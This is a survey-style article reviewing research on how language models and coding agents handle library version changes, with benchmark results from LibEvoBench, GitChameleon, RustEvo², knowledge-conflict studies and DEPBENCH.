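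The engineers' system first uses an index of Google's code to find each reference to an identifier, then references to those references, up to five steps away. Fixed patterns sort the results into places that need a change, places that don't, and places that someone has to examine. A version of Google's Gemini model, trained further on the company's code, then edits the files. The system discards an edit if it changes only spacing, does not parse, fails to build or fails the tests. It also prompts the model to check whether each edit was necessary, and discards those the model labels unnecessary. Developers inspect the remaining edits and send them to the owners of the code for approval.

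Over twelve months, three developers used the system for 39 migrations, which took 595 submitted code changes:

| Who wrote the code change | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 214 | 36% |
| The model, with later edits by developers | 229 | 38% |
| Developers alone | 152 | 26% |

Ziftci and colleagues also report that the model made 69% of the edits, measured in characters. That figure counts all text in the model's first version, including text that developers later rewrote or removed, so it is not an acceptance rate. The 36% is closer to one but strict, because a single correction moves the whole change to the second row, even if the change covers many files.

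People also did the work that the system could not. They edited files that were too long for the model, as well as code in Dart, a language the model had little training on. They updated stored test results with special tools, and for the two largest migrations they released the new code gradually to watch for problems. The developers estimated that the system halved the total time, but they had helped shape the system, and the study had no comparison group.

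Regular changes went more smoothly. Nikolov and colleagues describe migrating Google's older tests from version 3 to version 4 of JUnit, a Java testing library. The engineers already had a list of all the files, and they gave the model the rules that people follow when migrating by hand. They migrated 5,359 files in three months, and about 87% of the generated code was committed unchanged. In the migration of identification numbers, the same paper reports that the model wrote 80% of the submitted modifications, but in most cases someone had to undo at least some of its changes.

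Those projects relied on Google's tools and staff. *Byam* (Reyes, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2025) tested a smaller pipeline on 103 open-source Java projects that stopped compiling after a library upgrade. Byam gives a model the compiler's error message, the failing line and a list of API differences from a fixed comparison tool, and asks it to rewrite the file. Byam then rebuilds the project and runs its tests. Of the five small and medium-sized models tested, all available in early 2025, the best was OpenAI's o3-mini, which fully repaired 28 projects (27%). With only the code and the error message it repaired 24, so the extra information and step-by-step instructions made a modest difference.

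In the projects that still failed, o3-mini removed 78% of the original errors, but a single remaining error is enough to stop a build. In one project that began with 91 errors in 15 files, Byam fixed 86 errors, but only two files ended up error-free. The share of errors fixed is therefore a poor measure of how many upgrades a developer could accept without further work.

One successful repair involved Apache FOP, a library that produces PDF files. A function that used to take no arguments now required one:

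```java
FopFactory.newInstance()                        // old
FopFactory.newInstance(new File(".").toURI())   // o3-mini's repair
```

The compiler's message listed four acceptable forms of the new call but could not show which one suited the program. The model passed the program's current folder as the place where the library starts looking for files. The project built and its tests passed. If a program kept its images in another folder, the same repair might produce documents without the images.

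### What rules can do, and what needs judgment

Fixed rules are reliable when the old code determines the new code. Once someone has named the old API and its replacement, a tool can find calls by type, rename them, reorder arguments and update imports the same way every time. Nikolov and colleagues mostly use fixed tools to find the locations and validate the results, and use the model to make the edits. Fixed checks could also catch some of the model's mistakes earlier. In one of Byam's failures, o3-mini replaced a removed method, `parseEnchantment()`, with `getEnchantment()`, which did not exist in the new version either. Looking up the name in the new library would have exposed the error before the build.

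Migration requires judgment when the old code doesn't show what the new code should be. Someone may have to choose among plausible replacements, supply a value that the old call didn't need, decide how much neighbouring code to migrate at once, or interpret a failed test. In another of Byam's cases, changing the type of a logging object let the project compile, but a test then failed because an expected logging call never happened. Reyes and colleagues note that such a failure may come from the model's patch or from new behaviour in the library, and they leave distinguishing the two to future work.

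A language model can propose an answer to any of these questions, but at Google people still decided what to accept, and this limited the speed of the work. During the JUnit migration, the engineers held down the number of changes they generated each week so that reviewers could keep up. Spotify had a similar bottleneck in handling automated pull requests. *Rewriting All of Spotify's Code Base, All the Time* (Mitic and Kelly-Fenton, 2026) discusses this as one of the main problems of migrating code across thousands of repositories.

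## How often do models write code for the wrong library version?

The more often a model recalls the wrong version of a library, the more mistakes documentation, tests and reviewers have to catch. Researchers have measured how often this happens by counting deprecated calls in models' code completions, and by specifying a library version and checking whether the model's code is compatible with it.

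### Old code leads to old calls

Wang and colleagues released an early count in 2024 and published it at the software engineering conference ICSE in 2025. They took the 28,125 Python functions they had found for their 145 pairs of old and new APIs, cut each function off just before the API call, and asked seven models to write the next line. Six were small code models, and the seventh was the January 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

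When a model used either a deprecated API or its replacement, it used the deprecated one between 25% of the time (CodeGen-350m, the smallest model) and 37% (GPT-3.5). The surrounding code made a much larger difference than the model. The models used the deprecated API 70% to 90% of the time in functions originally written with it, but only 9% to 18% of the time in functions written with the replacement. Old and new functions tend to have different variable names and neighbouring calls, and the models mostly continued the pattern they were given. An agent adding a line to an old file is therefore more likely to write a deprecated call than one starting a new file.

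The overall rate depends on the mix of functions, about a third of which used the old API. If half had used it, GPT-3.5's rate would have been about 49%. The percentages also leave out the 77% to 91% of completions in which a model called something else or nothing. GPT-3.5 wrote a deprecated call from the list in about 5% of all its completions.

The rates varied by library, from under 25% for NumPy, scikit-learn and TensorFlow to between 50% and 70% for PyTorch. Wang and colleagues suggest that models confuse two APIs more easily when programmers use them in similar code. Their example is the change from `torch.lstsq` to `torch.linalg.lstsq`. They say the parameters stayed the same, but the new function takes its arguments in the reverse order. One remedy they tested swaps in the new name and has the model write the arguments again, which would allow for such a change. It removed more than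 85% of the deprecated calls from each of the six open models.

The study did not account for which library version each project used. Some deprecated calls may have been correct for a project pinned to an old release, so the rates measure a preference for deprecated APIs rather than how often the code was wrong.

### Asking for a particular version

Cipollone and colleagues addressed this problem in LibEvoBench (June 2026), which has about 124,000 questions on 29 versions of three Python libraries: ten each of PyTorch and NumPy, and nine of SciPy. They traced every public API through these versions. An API counts as stable if it has the same parameters in every version, and as changing if maintainers added it, removed it or altered its parameters.

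In the API calling task, the model fills in a missing call in real code from a project that pins its library version. In API identification, the model gets a module and a description of a function with the name blanked out, and has to supply the name. In signature recall, the model gets a function's name and a library version, and has to list all the parameters.

The researchers ran 13 models without tools or step-by-step reasoning, to measure learned knowledge alone. These are the average scores for seven of them:

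| Model | Stable APIs | Changing APIs | Gap in points | SEUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 | 86.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 | 85.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84.3 | 71.7 | 12.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 | 67.9 |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 63.3 | 54.7 | 8.6 | 52.6 |

Every model did worse on changing APIs than on stable ones, and the gap was widest for the newest library versions. Scores on stable APIs hardly varied from version to version. Larger Qwen3.5 models scored higher overall, but all three sizes declined by about the same amount on recent versions. Cipollone and colleagues found the same pattern in three other libraries (Django, Transformers and aiohttp), using fewer models and tasks.

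The gap has narrowed over time, from 12.6 points for GPT-4.1 to about 6 for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Part of the improvement may come from testing every model on the same 29 library versions, because newer models were trained on more code written for them. A fairer comparison would test each model on the releases closest to its training cutoff. The newest model tested, GPT-5.5, dates from April 2026, and all of Anthropic's current models are more recent. Anthropic's models probably handle the 29 versions better, but the scores give little idea of how well they handle libraries released in late 2026.

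### What kinds of mistakes models make

LibEvoBench sorts wrong answers by looking them up in the history of each library. An invented name or parameter appears in none of the tested versions. A wrong but real answer is a function that exists in the requested version but is not the expected one. An anachronistic answer belongs only to other tested versions. The table shows how two models did on PyTorch's changing APIs:

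| Model and task | Correct | Wrong but real | Anachronistic | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, naming a function | 54.8% | 10.0% | 0.4% | 34.2% |
| GPT-5.5, naming a function | 84.3% | 8.0% | 0.5% | 6.7% |
| GPT-5.1, listing parameters | 61.5% | n/a | 12.2% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.5, listing parameters | 87.1% | n/a | 6.3% | 6.5% |

Models rarely named functions from the wrong library version, but they made this mistake more often with parameters. Across all models and libraries, 4% to 14% of the parameters they listed in the signature recall task were from the wrong version. The rate was under 3% when models wrote a call inside real code, where they could leave some parameters out.

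The low rate for function names is not directly comparable to the 25% to 37% that Wang and colleagues reported, because the two studies count different things. LibEvoBench treats a deprecated function as present as long as the documentation lists it. If a model answers `torch.lstsq` for PyTorch 1.10 when the expected answer is `torch.linalg.lstsq`, LibEvoBench counts the answer as a wrong function that exists. Many of the deprecated calls in the earlier study would have been in this class. The class can also include good code, since another function may do the same job as the expected one.

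### A single score for version knowledge

Cipollone and colleagues combine the results into the Software Evolution Understanding Score (SEUS). For each library and task, S is a model's score on stable APIs in one version, E is its score on changing APIs in that version, and A is the share of its changing-API answers that are anachronistic.

```
B    = 2 × S × E / (S + E)
SEUS = average over all libraries and tasks of
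       [ mean of B − 0.5 × standard deviation of E − 0.5 × A ]
```

The formula takes the mean and standard deviation across a library's versions. B is the harmonic mean of S and E, which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average. For example, a model with 90 on stable APIs and 50 on changing ones scores 64, while the ordinary average would be 70. The standard deviation term lowers the score of a model that does much better on some versions than others, and the last term penalises anachronisms. For GPT-5.4, the harmonic mean of the overall scores is 89.1. Subtracting penalties of 2.0 and 1.0 gives 86.1, close to the official 86.0, which is the average of the separate results for each library and task.

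The penalties have little effect on the ranking, which hardly changed when Cipollone and colleagues tried 25 combinations of weights from 0 to 1. Ranking the 13 models by their scores on changing APIs alone gives almost the same order as SEUS. The anachronism penalty ranges only from 0.9 to 1.8 points, so a high SEUS mainly means that a model knows these libraries well. The anachronism rates themselves are a more direct measure of how often a model mixes up versions.

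### Does it help to name the version?

In the API calling task, giving models a description of the missing function, without its name, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points compared with giving them the code alone. Adding the library version to that description made almost no difference. On PyTorch's changing APIs, it changed accuracy by −0.1 to 1.6 points for the three models with published figures.

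The description came from the library's documentation and explained what the missing call was supposed to do, which was often unclear from the surrounding code. It did not mention any change to the API, and the researchers had removed references to versions, so this gain is not evidence that documentation corrects outdated knowledge.

Cipollone and colleagues conclude that models react to a version number but lack the knowledge to use it. The number may also have helped little because models seldom named a function from the wrong version, which left few mistakes to correct. It might help more with parameters, where anachronisms are common, but the parameter tasks always included it, so there are no results without it for comparison.

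Gains were slightly larger in a benchmark that runs the code. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues, 2026) tested two sizes of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS, and Kimi-K2.5, on 316 programming tasks, each with older and newer versions of the libraries. Naming the library and version raised the share of correct first attempts by 1.8 to 3.8 points with the older versions, and changed it by −0.7 to 3.0 points with the newer ones. Without a version number, all three models did about 10 points better with the newer libraries, which suggests that their usual code suited those versions better. That would explain why naming the version tended to help more with the older ones.

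Developers do not always name a version, and a new project may have no pinned version to follow. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (May 2026) examines the earlier problem of which versions models choose when nobody specifies one.

The lack of reasoning in the main LibEvoBench runs does not explain the gap either. Cipollone and colleagues repeated the PyTorch tests with reasoning switched on for three models. Scores rose, but the gap still widened towards newer versions. For GPT-5.1 it widened from 5.2 to 21.7 points with reasoning, compared with 7.5 to 24.8 without. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 it widened from 4.7 to 10.9 points with reasoning.

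They also gave Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 API-calling questions, and it never used the tool. This fits their argument that a model searches only when it detects a gap in its knowledge. But they also instructed the model to output only the missing code, which may have discouraged searching. An agent working on a whole project might behave differently.

### Tests that run the code

*GitChameleon 2.0* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2026) contains 328 Python problems about documented breaking changes in 26 libraries. Each prompt names a version, and held-out tests run the model's code with that version installed. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, early enough for most of the models to have seen them in training. The benchmark therefore tests whether a model can pick the right version from several it has learned.

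One problem asks for a violin plot in version 0.13.0 of seaborn, a plotting library, with the smoothing bandwidth scaled to 1.5. GPT-4o-mini used the deprecated parameter:

```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)
```

The test rejected this and named two replacements, `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. Most of the large commercial models solved 48% to 51% of the problems in one attempt, and the best result was 55.2%, from Gemini 3 Flash. Scores on LiveCodeBench, a general programming benchmark, were almost no guide to these results (a correlation of 0.13). The table compares several ways of using three of the models:

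| Model | One attempt | With retrieved documentation | After seeing a test error | In a coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% | 55.5% (Goose), 54.6% (Cline) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% | 48.8% (Claude Code), 44.8% (Cline) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% | 54.0% (Mini-SWE Agent) |

Each figure has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so small differences mean little. Misra and colleagues' best result with retrieved documentation was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. The search returned only about half of the relevant documents, so many of the failures may have come from missing pages. The search was also easier than a real one because the collection held just 536 documents, each relevant to at least one problem, according to *GitChameleon* (Misra, Islah and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper.

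Error messages helped models more than documentation did. When a model's first attempt failed, the researchers showed it the error from a separate, visible test and let it try again. Some of the new answers passed only that test. GPT-4.1's scores on the visible and held-out tests differed by less than a point after the first attempt and by 13 points after the second.

The coding agents could use the internet and run commands, but Claude Code scored the same as its model did alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers gave a simpler agent a search tool, with or without a sandbox for running code. The sandbox raised the success rate in eight of nine combinations of model and search tool, including from 41.7% to 55.3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems in one attempt without tools, and only 24% to 34% as an agent that could search but not run code.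 Running the code helped these models find version errors more reliably than searching the web did. These models are at least a generation old, and newer agents may use both tools better.

Mistakes are more frequent in libraries that change quickly. In *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code*, Majdoub, Hamid and colleagues (2026) examined 100 files that models including Mistral and DeepSeek had written with frameworks for building AI applications, such as LangChain. They found import errors (mistakes in the lines that load library code) in 84 of them. They classed only 7.5% of the errors as deprecated imports, but 41% were wrong paths to real code, some of which predated a reorganisation. In their opening example, GPT-5.2 wrote three import lines that did not work with the current LangChain. For example, it imported the PDF loader from `langchain.document_loaders`,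 its location before the maintainers moved it to `langchain_community.document_loaders`.

### Is the training cutoff to blame?

The obvious explanation for these errors is that a model cannot know about changes made after its cutoff. Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo²*, tested this with changes to the programming language Rust and its packages. They used a model to write a programming task for each change, and checked both that a solution passed its tests and that it used the intended API. They then compared 204 tasks based on releases from July to October 2023, which they counted as before every model's cutoff, with 220 tasks based on releases from September 2024 to January 2025, after every cutoff. The figures are averages for five models:

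| What the model received | Changes before the cutoff | Changes after the cutoff | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task alone | 56.1% | 32.5% | 23.6 |
| The task and information about the API | 70.9% | 41.4% | 29.5 |

The gap grew when models were given the information they lacked, so missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Liang and colleagues suggest that models make better use of information about APIs they already know. The later tasks may also have been harder, since the two sets covered different APIs. Some kinds of change were much harder than others. Even with information supplied, the ten models in the wider study solved 66% of tasks about newly stable functions but 38% of those about changed behaviour.

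The models also solved nearly a third of the later tasks without any information. They could guess some solutions from similar functions. Rust's developers release many functions in an unstable form before declaring them stable, so a model may have seen a function before its official release.

LibEvoBench seems to contradict the cutoff explanation. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 have cutoffs later than all 29 library versions, but they also did worse on changing APIs, especially in newer versions. For models with cutoffs in the middle of the range, scores on changing APIs fell by 4.8 points among versions released before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points among later ones. Scores on stable APIs stayed flat before and after the cutoff. Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code for each version had accumulated by the time of training, rather than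 on whether the version came out before or after the cutoff.

Both results can be true because training data contains few examples of an API released just before the cutoff and almost none of one released later. A stable function in a new release does not have this problem, since code written for earlier releases uses it the same way. The flat scores on stable APIs therefore show that a recent release date does no harm by itself, but a recent change to an API still can. The Rust results also fit this explanation. Liang and colleagues left out releases from the eleven months between their two groups, so they could not tell a sudden drop at the cutoff from a steady decline.

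One of their examples shows that a model may not use a library feature even if it became stable before the model's training cutoff. Rust's developers made the function `first_chunk_mut` stable in March 2024, a month before the cutoff of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Given a task that suited the function, the model wrote an older and less safe solution. It used the new function once the researchers told it about the change.

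Nobody in these studies counted examples in the models' training data, so it is still an inference that models struggle with new functions because they have seen little code that uses them. New functions may also be harder to recall because they are more specialised than old ones. Researchers could separate the two explanations by testing the same functions on models with successively later cutoffs. If scarce examples are the cause, scores should rise as more code using those functions accumulates.

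Liang and colleagues also tried retrieving documentation for changes after the cutoff, which raised the average score from 34.9% to 48.4% for a slightly different set of five models. They estimate that retrieval closed about 60% of the gap to the scores with full API information. But the full-information scores they give match those for the entire dataset, which includes older, easier changes. On the later changes alone, DeepSeek-v3 scored 46.4% with full information and 46.5% with retrieval.

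### Training models to tell versions apart

Some researchers have tried to change what models know. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) uses model editing, which alters a model's weights to replace a particular piece of knowledge, in this case a deprecated API. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) uses machine unlearning, which trains a model to stop producing something it has learned. Both methods risk making models write the wrong code for projects that use old versions. For example, a project pinned to PyTorch 1.8 needs `torch.lstsq`, which a model may no longer produce after editing or unlearning. Tests of either method should therefore include projects on both old and new versions.

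*Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) compares methods for generating code that matches a stated library version. One method is a mixture of experts, in which different parts of a model handle different inputs. On migration tasks where a deprecated API still worked, it scored 80.5% when deprecated calls counted as correct and 50.0% when they did not. More than a third of its working solutions therefore used a deprecated call, which a test that only runs the code would not detect.

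*ReCode* (2025) trains a model to apply library updates described in its prompt, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers. This avoids retraining for every new release, but it depends on the model following the description over what it learned earlier, and *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cautions that even correct documentation does not guarantee this.

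## Do models follow documentation that contradicts what they learned?

Researchers studied knowledge conflicts with questions about general facts before they turned to code. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the term covers contradictions between supplied text and learned knowledge, between two supplied texts, and within learned knowledge itself. A library change can produce all three. A changelog may contradict what the model learned, a search may return pages for two versions, and the training data may contain both `torch.lstsq` and `torch.linalg.lstsq`. Most experiments concern supplied text that contradicts learned knowledge.

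### When models keep their answer and when they give way

Early results seemed to disagree. Longpre and colleagues (2021) took passages that answered a question, replaced the correct name with a wrong one, and found that models kept their learned answer about 47% of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) wrote fluent passages supporting a wrong answer, and models adopted it about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the quality of the text, because the rest of a passage still fits the original answer after the name is replaced. The first two studies also used different models, which may explain part of the gap.

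Jeripity Venkata then tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film, each with one sentence that asserted a wrong answer. The table shows how often two of the models adopted it:

| When the model saw the false sentence | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the question | 99.1% | 98.4% |
| After it had already given its own answer | 85.1% | 84.0% |
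| The same, for the best-known third of subjects | 71.7% | 71.0% |
| With an instruction to use its own knowledge (100 questions) | 7.6% | 6.1% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 accepted the false sentence almost every time unless they had already committed to an answer or were told to rely on their own knowledge. But they often would have been wrong anyway. Without the false sentence, Claude answered 52% of the questions correctly and GPT-5.5 answered 62%.

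*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) ran a harder test, using only claims that a model asserted consistently while rejecting the alternative. When told to answer from the passage alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate if the passage made an implausible claim (such as that a dance party carved the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos) than if it agreed with the model. When told to ignore the passage and use its own knowledge, GPT-5.2 was 89.2% accurate with an agreeing passage and 33.7% accurate with a plausible contradicting one. Instructions therefore had a weaker effect than in Jeripity Venkata's experiment, perhaps because the models held these beliefs more firmly or because the passages were longer.

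These results suggest that models would tend to follow library documentation, which is usually fluent and plausible. But APIs change, and according to Jeripity Venkata's summary, Marjanović and colleagues (2024) found that models resisted contradicting text more when the fact was one that changes over time. Whether a fact changes predicted resistance better than its popularity did. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026), a keynote on this line of research, explains that a model can learn contradictory versions of a changing fact from its training data. Jeripity Venkata's questions were mostly about facts that don't change, which may be one reason the models followed contradicting text so readily.

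Larger models do not always follow supplied text better than smaller ones. *Code over Words* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on Baba Is You, a puzzle game in which players can rewrite the rules. Larger models were sometimes worse than smaller ones at accepting a rule such as "lava is safe". The trend reversed when the researchers expressed the rules as executable code and trained models on contradictory examples.

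### Telling a model that a function is gone

In an early test, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025, *That's Deprecated!*) asked three small Llama 3 models to solve short Python problems, then told each model that a function in its solution had been removed from Python and asked again. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, kept using the function in 83% of its answers. When the notice also named a replacement, 52% of the answers still used only the old function and 14% used both.

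But the notices were false, so a model that ignored them usually wrote code that works in real Python. Bae and colleagues also conclude that naming a replacement may make models less successful, but their figures are mixed. For the largest model, the share of answers that worked and avoided the old function rose from 14% to 19% when the notice named a replacement. For the middle-sized model, it fell from 11% to 9%.

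### A test with 270 real changes

*When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) uses 270 real changes from releases of popular Python libraries after December 2023. Of these, 45 are deprecated or removed APIs with a named replacement, 128 are APIs with a modified name, parameters or return type, and 97 are new APIs. 60% of the cases come from SciPy and NumPy.

The researchers tested 11 models: three sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, three of CodeLlama, four of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (a family trained to reason before answering), and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Each model had to write a short program that demonstrated the changed API. In one condition, the prompt contained only a short notice of the change, such as that `scipy.histogram` had been removed and `numpy.histogram` should be used instead. In the other, it also contained the API's full documentation, with parameters and usage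 notes.

Ashik and colleagues scored the answers in two stages. GPT-5 mini first judged whether each program used the change at all, even incorrectly. The researchers then ran the programs that passed, using the library release that introduced the change.

```
adoption rate   = answers that at least partly adopt the change / all answers
executable rate = answers that run / answers that at least partly adopt the change
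```

Full documentation improved both rates. These are averages for the 11 models:

| Kind of change | Adopted, notice only | Adopted, with documentation | Of those, ran: notice only | Of those, ran: with documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed (45) | 59% | 95% | 46% | 77% |
| Modified (128) | 77% | 87% | 44% | 58% |
| New (97) | 88% | 97% | 38% | 64% |
| Average of the three | 74.64% | 92.87% | 42.55% | 66.36% |

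With only a notice, models usually tried to use a new API because the notice named it, but they had to guess its parameters. Documentation supplied those parameters. It helped least with modified APIs, and Ashik and colleagues suggest that a small change to a familiar function conflicts more strongly with what a model has learned. Liang and colleagues' Rust results show a similar pattern.

The content of the documentation also matters more for modified APIs than for new ones. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an older open model, on tasks it had failed three times without help. With usage examples, it solved 61.2% of the tasks about APIs with changed parameters. Adding the API's full name and parameter list raised this to 71.4%, but made almost no difference for new APIs (68.5% to 69.1%). An example shows one correct call but may not show what changed,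 so a model given a changelog entry with only an example could keep using old parameters.

### What the executable rate leaves out

The executable rate covers only answers that adopted the change, so it can overstate a model's overall chance of success. On the 128 modified APIs, GPT-4o mini adopted the change in 121 answers when given the notice alone, and 94 of those ran, an executable rate of 78%. With documentation, it adopted the change in 124 answers, but only 87 of those ran, or 70%. As a share of all 128 tasks, success fell from 73.4% to 68.0%, even though adoption rose.

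A difference of seven answers could be due to chance. CodeLlama-13B had a much larger drop on the same tasks, from 44 programs that ran to 17. Ashik and colleagues do not explain either result. Longer documentation may have led these models to write more elaborate programs, with more parameters to get wrong. The other nine models all did better on modified APIs when given documentation.

The table gives the number of GPT-4o mini's answers that adopted the change and ran. The last column adds instructions to reason first and check the answer afterwards:

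| Kind of change | Notice only | With documentation | With documentation, reasoning and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated or removed (45) | 25 | 40 | 40 |
| Modified (128) | 94 | 87 | 96 |
| New (97) | 34 | 68 | 79 |
| All (270) | 153 (57%) | 195 (72%) | 215 (80%) |

For the same model, documentation doubled the success rate on new APIs but didn't help with modified ones. Across the combined answers of all 11 models, documentation raised the success rate from about 34% with the notice alone to about 58%.

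Even these figures may be too high, because any program that runs counts as a success, whether or not a silent change like the one to `torch.floor_divide` makes its answers wrong.

### Asking the model to check its own answer

Ashik and colleagues tried two additions to the prompt that included documentation. For chain-of-thought prompting, they told the model to analyse the notice and documentation before writing any code. For self-checking, they told it to review the finished program and rewrite it if necessary. For a deprecated API, the model had to check that the old function was gone, that the replacement had all its required parameters, that no arguments were invented, and that the code was valid Python. The model checked by rereading its answer, without running the program.

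Chain-of-thought prompting raised the average executable rate only from 66.4% to 67.9%. Adding self-checking raised it to 73.9%. The paper reports the total gain as 11.33%, which is a relative increase equal to about 7.5 percentage points. Adoption barely changed because it was already high.

The gains from self-checking came mainly on modified APIs (58% to 68%) and new ones (64% to 75%), and a few models accounted for much of them. Nearly half of the gain on modified APIs came from CodeLlama-13B, which recovered from an unusually poor result with documentation. The four DeepSeek-R1 models produced most of the gain on new APIs, while the DeepSeek-Coder and CodeLlama models hardly improved. Self-checking may therefore do more to fix weaknesses in particular models than to help models in general follow documentation. The researchers did not test self-checking without chain-of-thought prompting,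 so its separate effect is uncertain.

A coding agent could find many of the same mistakes by running its program and reading the errors. Self-checking would therefore help most with changes that raise no error. To catch those, the agent would need instructions to compare the program's behaviour with the documentation, a step that the checklist for deprecated APIs did not include.

### Why answers failed

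Even with documentation, reasoning and self-checking, 976 of the 2,970 answers failed. Of these, 195 did not adopt the change, and 781 adopted it but did not run. GPT-5 mini sorted both groups by cause, and its labels matched the researchers' in 45 of 50 cases.

Among the 195 answers that did not adopt the change, 42% left it out entirely, 16% used only the old API, and 12% mixed old and new. For new APIs, the most common failure was to invent a function that did not exist. In one case, the prompt asked GPT-4o mini to demonstrate `np.unique_values`, which NumPy introduced in June 2024. It used the older `np.unique` instead, and the new name appeared only as a variable:

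```python
unique_values = np.unique(array)
```

This line finds the distinct values, so a developer might have no objection to it. It counts as a failure only because the task was to demonstrate the new function. In a real project, whether such an answer matters would depend on why someone wanted the change.

Of the 781 programs that adopted the change but did not run, 27% failed because of wrong parameters and 16% because of false assumptions about how the API behaved. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o mini used the right new SciPy function, `cubature`, but passed it the name of an integration rule that SciPy does not accept. Another 48% failed for reasons unrelated to the change, such as syntax errors.

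These causes make it hard to tell how many failures came from outdated knowledge. Only about 56 answers clearly used an old API, alone or alongside the new one. Outdated knowledge probably also caused some of the omissions and wrong parameters, but a syntax error is not evidence that a model relied on what it learned over the documentation. Ashik and colleagues did not compare these results with the same models' performance on unchanged APIs, given equally full documentation. Their results therefore show how well models use documentation for changed APIs, but not how much the contradiction itself lowers performance.

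### Would current models do better?

The researchers chose models with training cutoffs before December 2023 so that the training data would not include the changes. Those models do not represent the ones developers use in late 2026. No one appears to have repeated the experiment with models released in 2026. *NovelAPIBench*, the closest follow-up, also used older open models.

Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models would ignore fewer notices. In the test of general facts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 almost always accepted a sentence that contradicted what they had learned. Recent models also made good use of the descriptions in LibEvoBench, although those did not contradict anything. Newer models' better general coding should also mean fewer syntax errors. It is less clear whether they would still use old parameters after reading about a small change, and GPT-5.2's difficulty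 with passages that contradicted what it had learned is a reason for caution.

The test was also easier in some ways than ordinary development. Ashik and colleagues report that 27 of the 45 deprecation cases involved APIs that predate December 2023, apparently referring to the replacements. The models would already have known many of these. A model that switches from `scipy.histogram` to `numpy.histogram` has to stop using the old function, but it doesn't have to learn a new one. This may be why models did so well on deprecations once they had the documentation.

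More importantly, every prompt named the change and asked for code that used it. An agent working on a project has to notice that a change applies, often while reading files full of old calls. It may also write the old call itself before opening the documentation. In a similar condition, where Claude and GPT-5.5 had already given an answer, they accepted the contradicting sentence about 85% of the time instead of 98% or 99%. An agent that reads the documentation before writing any code might resist it less, but nobody has tested that with library changes.

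The automated scoring adds some uncertainty. GPT-5 mini's judgements of whether an answer adopted the change matched the researchers' labels for 91.4% of 1,000 sampled answers. When models were given documentation, it classified only 7% of their answers as ignoring the change. Because its error rate was about 9%, the true figure could be noticeably higher or lower. Sun and colleagues also found that GPT-4o, when used as a judge, sometimes marked an answer wrong for contradicting its own knowledge, even though the answer agreed with the supplied text. A judge with outdated knowledge of a library could make the same mistake.

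Training can improve how well a model uses documentation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on tasks with documentation for one set of APIs, then tested it on others. With documentation for the new APIs, its success rate rose from 71.3% to between 82.8% and 85.3%, depending on the training method. Without documentation, it solved at most 2.3% of the tasks, so it had learned to use documentation rather than learned the APIs. Training of this kind could also make a model more likely to follow false documentation. The sentences that Claude and GPT-5.5 readily accepted in the test of general facts were all false.

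## Can coding agents complete a real library upgrade?

A developer upgrading a library usually starts with only a new version number, and has to find out what changed, which parts of the project it affects and how to repair them. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents on this whole job with DEPBENCH, a benchmark of 203 upgrades. The best agent completed 100 of them.

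### How DEPBENCH turns pull requests into tasks

Luo and colleagues started from pull requests that Dependabot and similar bots had opened on GitHub. These bots change only version numbers, so the researchers kept only requests in which people had also edited the program or its tests before merging. That left 4,660 candidates, which further checks reduced to 203: 68 for JavaScript (npm and yarn), 65 for Java (Maven), 40 for Go, 20 for Rust (Cargo) and 10 for Python.

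Each agent gets the project as it stood before the upgrade and a standard instruction naming the upgrade to make. It has an hour to change the version, repair the code and run any tests. It can download packages and read documentation online, but the test system blocks the project's own GitHub pages because the developers' repair is public there. When the agent finishes, the system adds held-out tests from the original pull request and runs them.

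Pull requests often mix an upgrade with other work. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) collected 178 migration tasks from 120 projects. Luo and colleagues audited these tasks and found one in which the developers had reorganised a program for multiple-choice tests and corrected its scoring, although no library change had broken anything. Luo and colleagues also found that task descriptions based on the developers' repair could reveal the new function's name or the files to edit.

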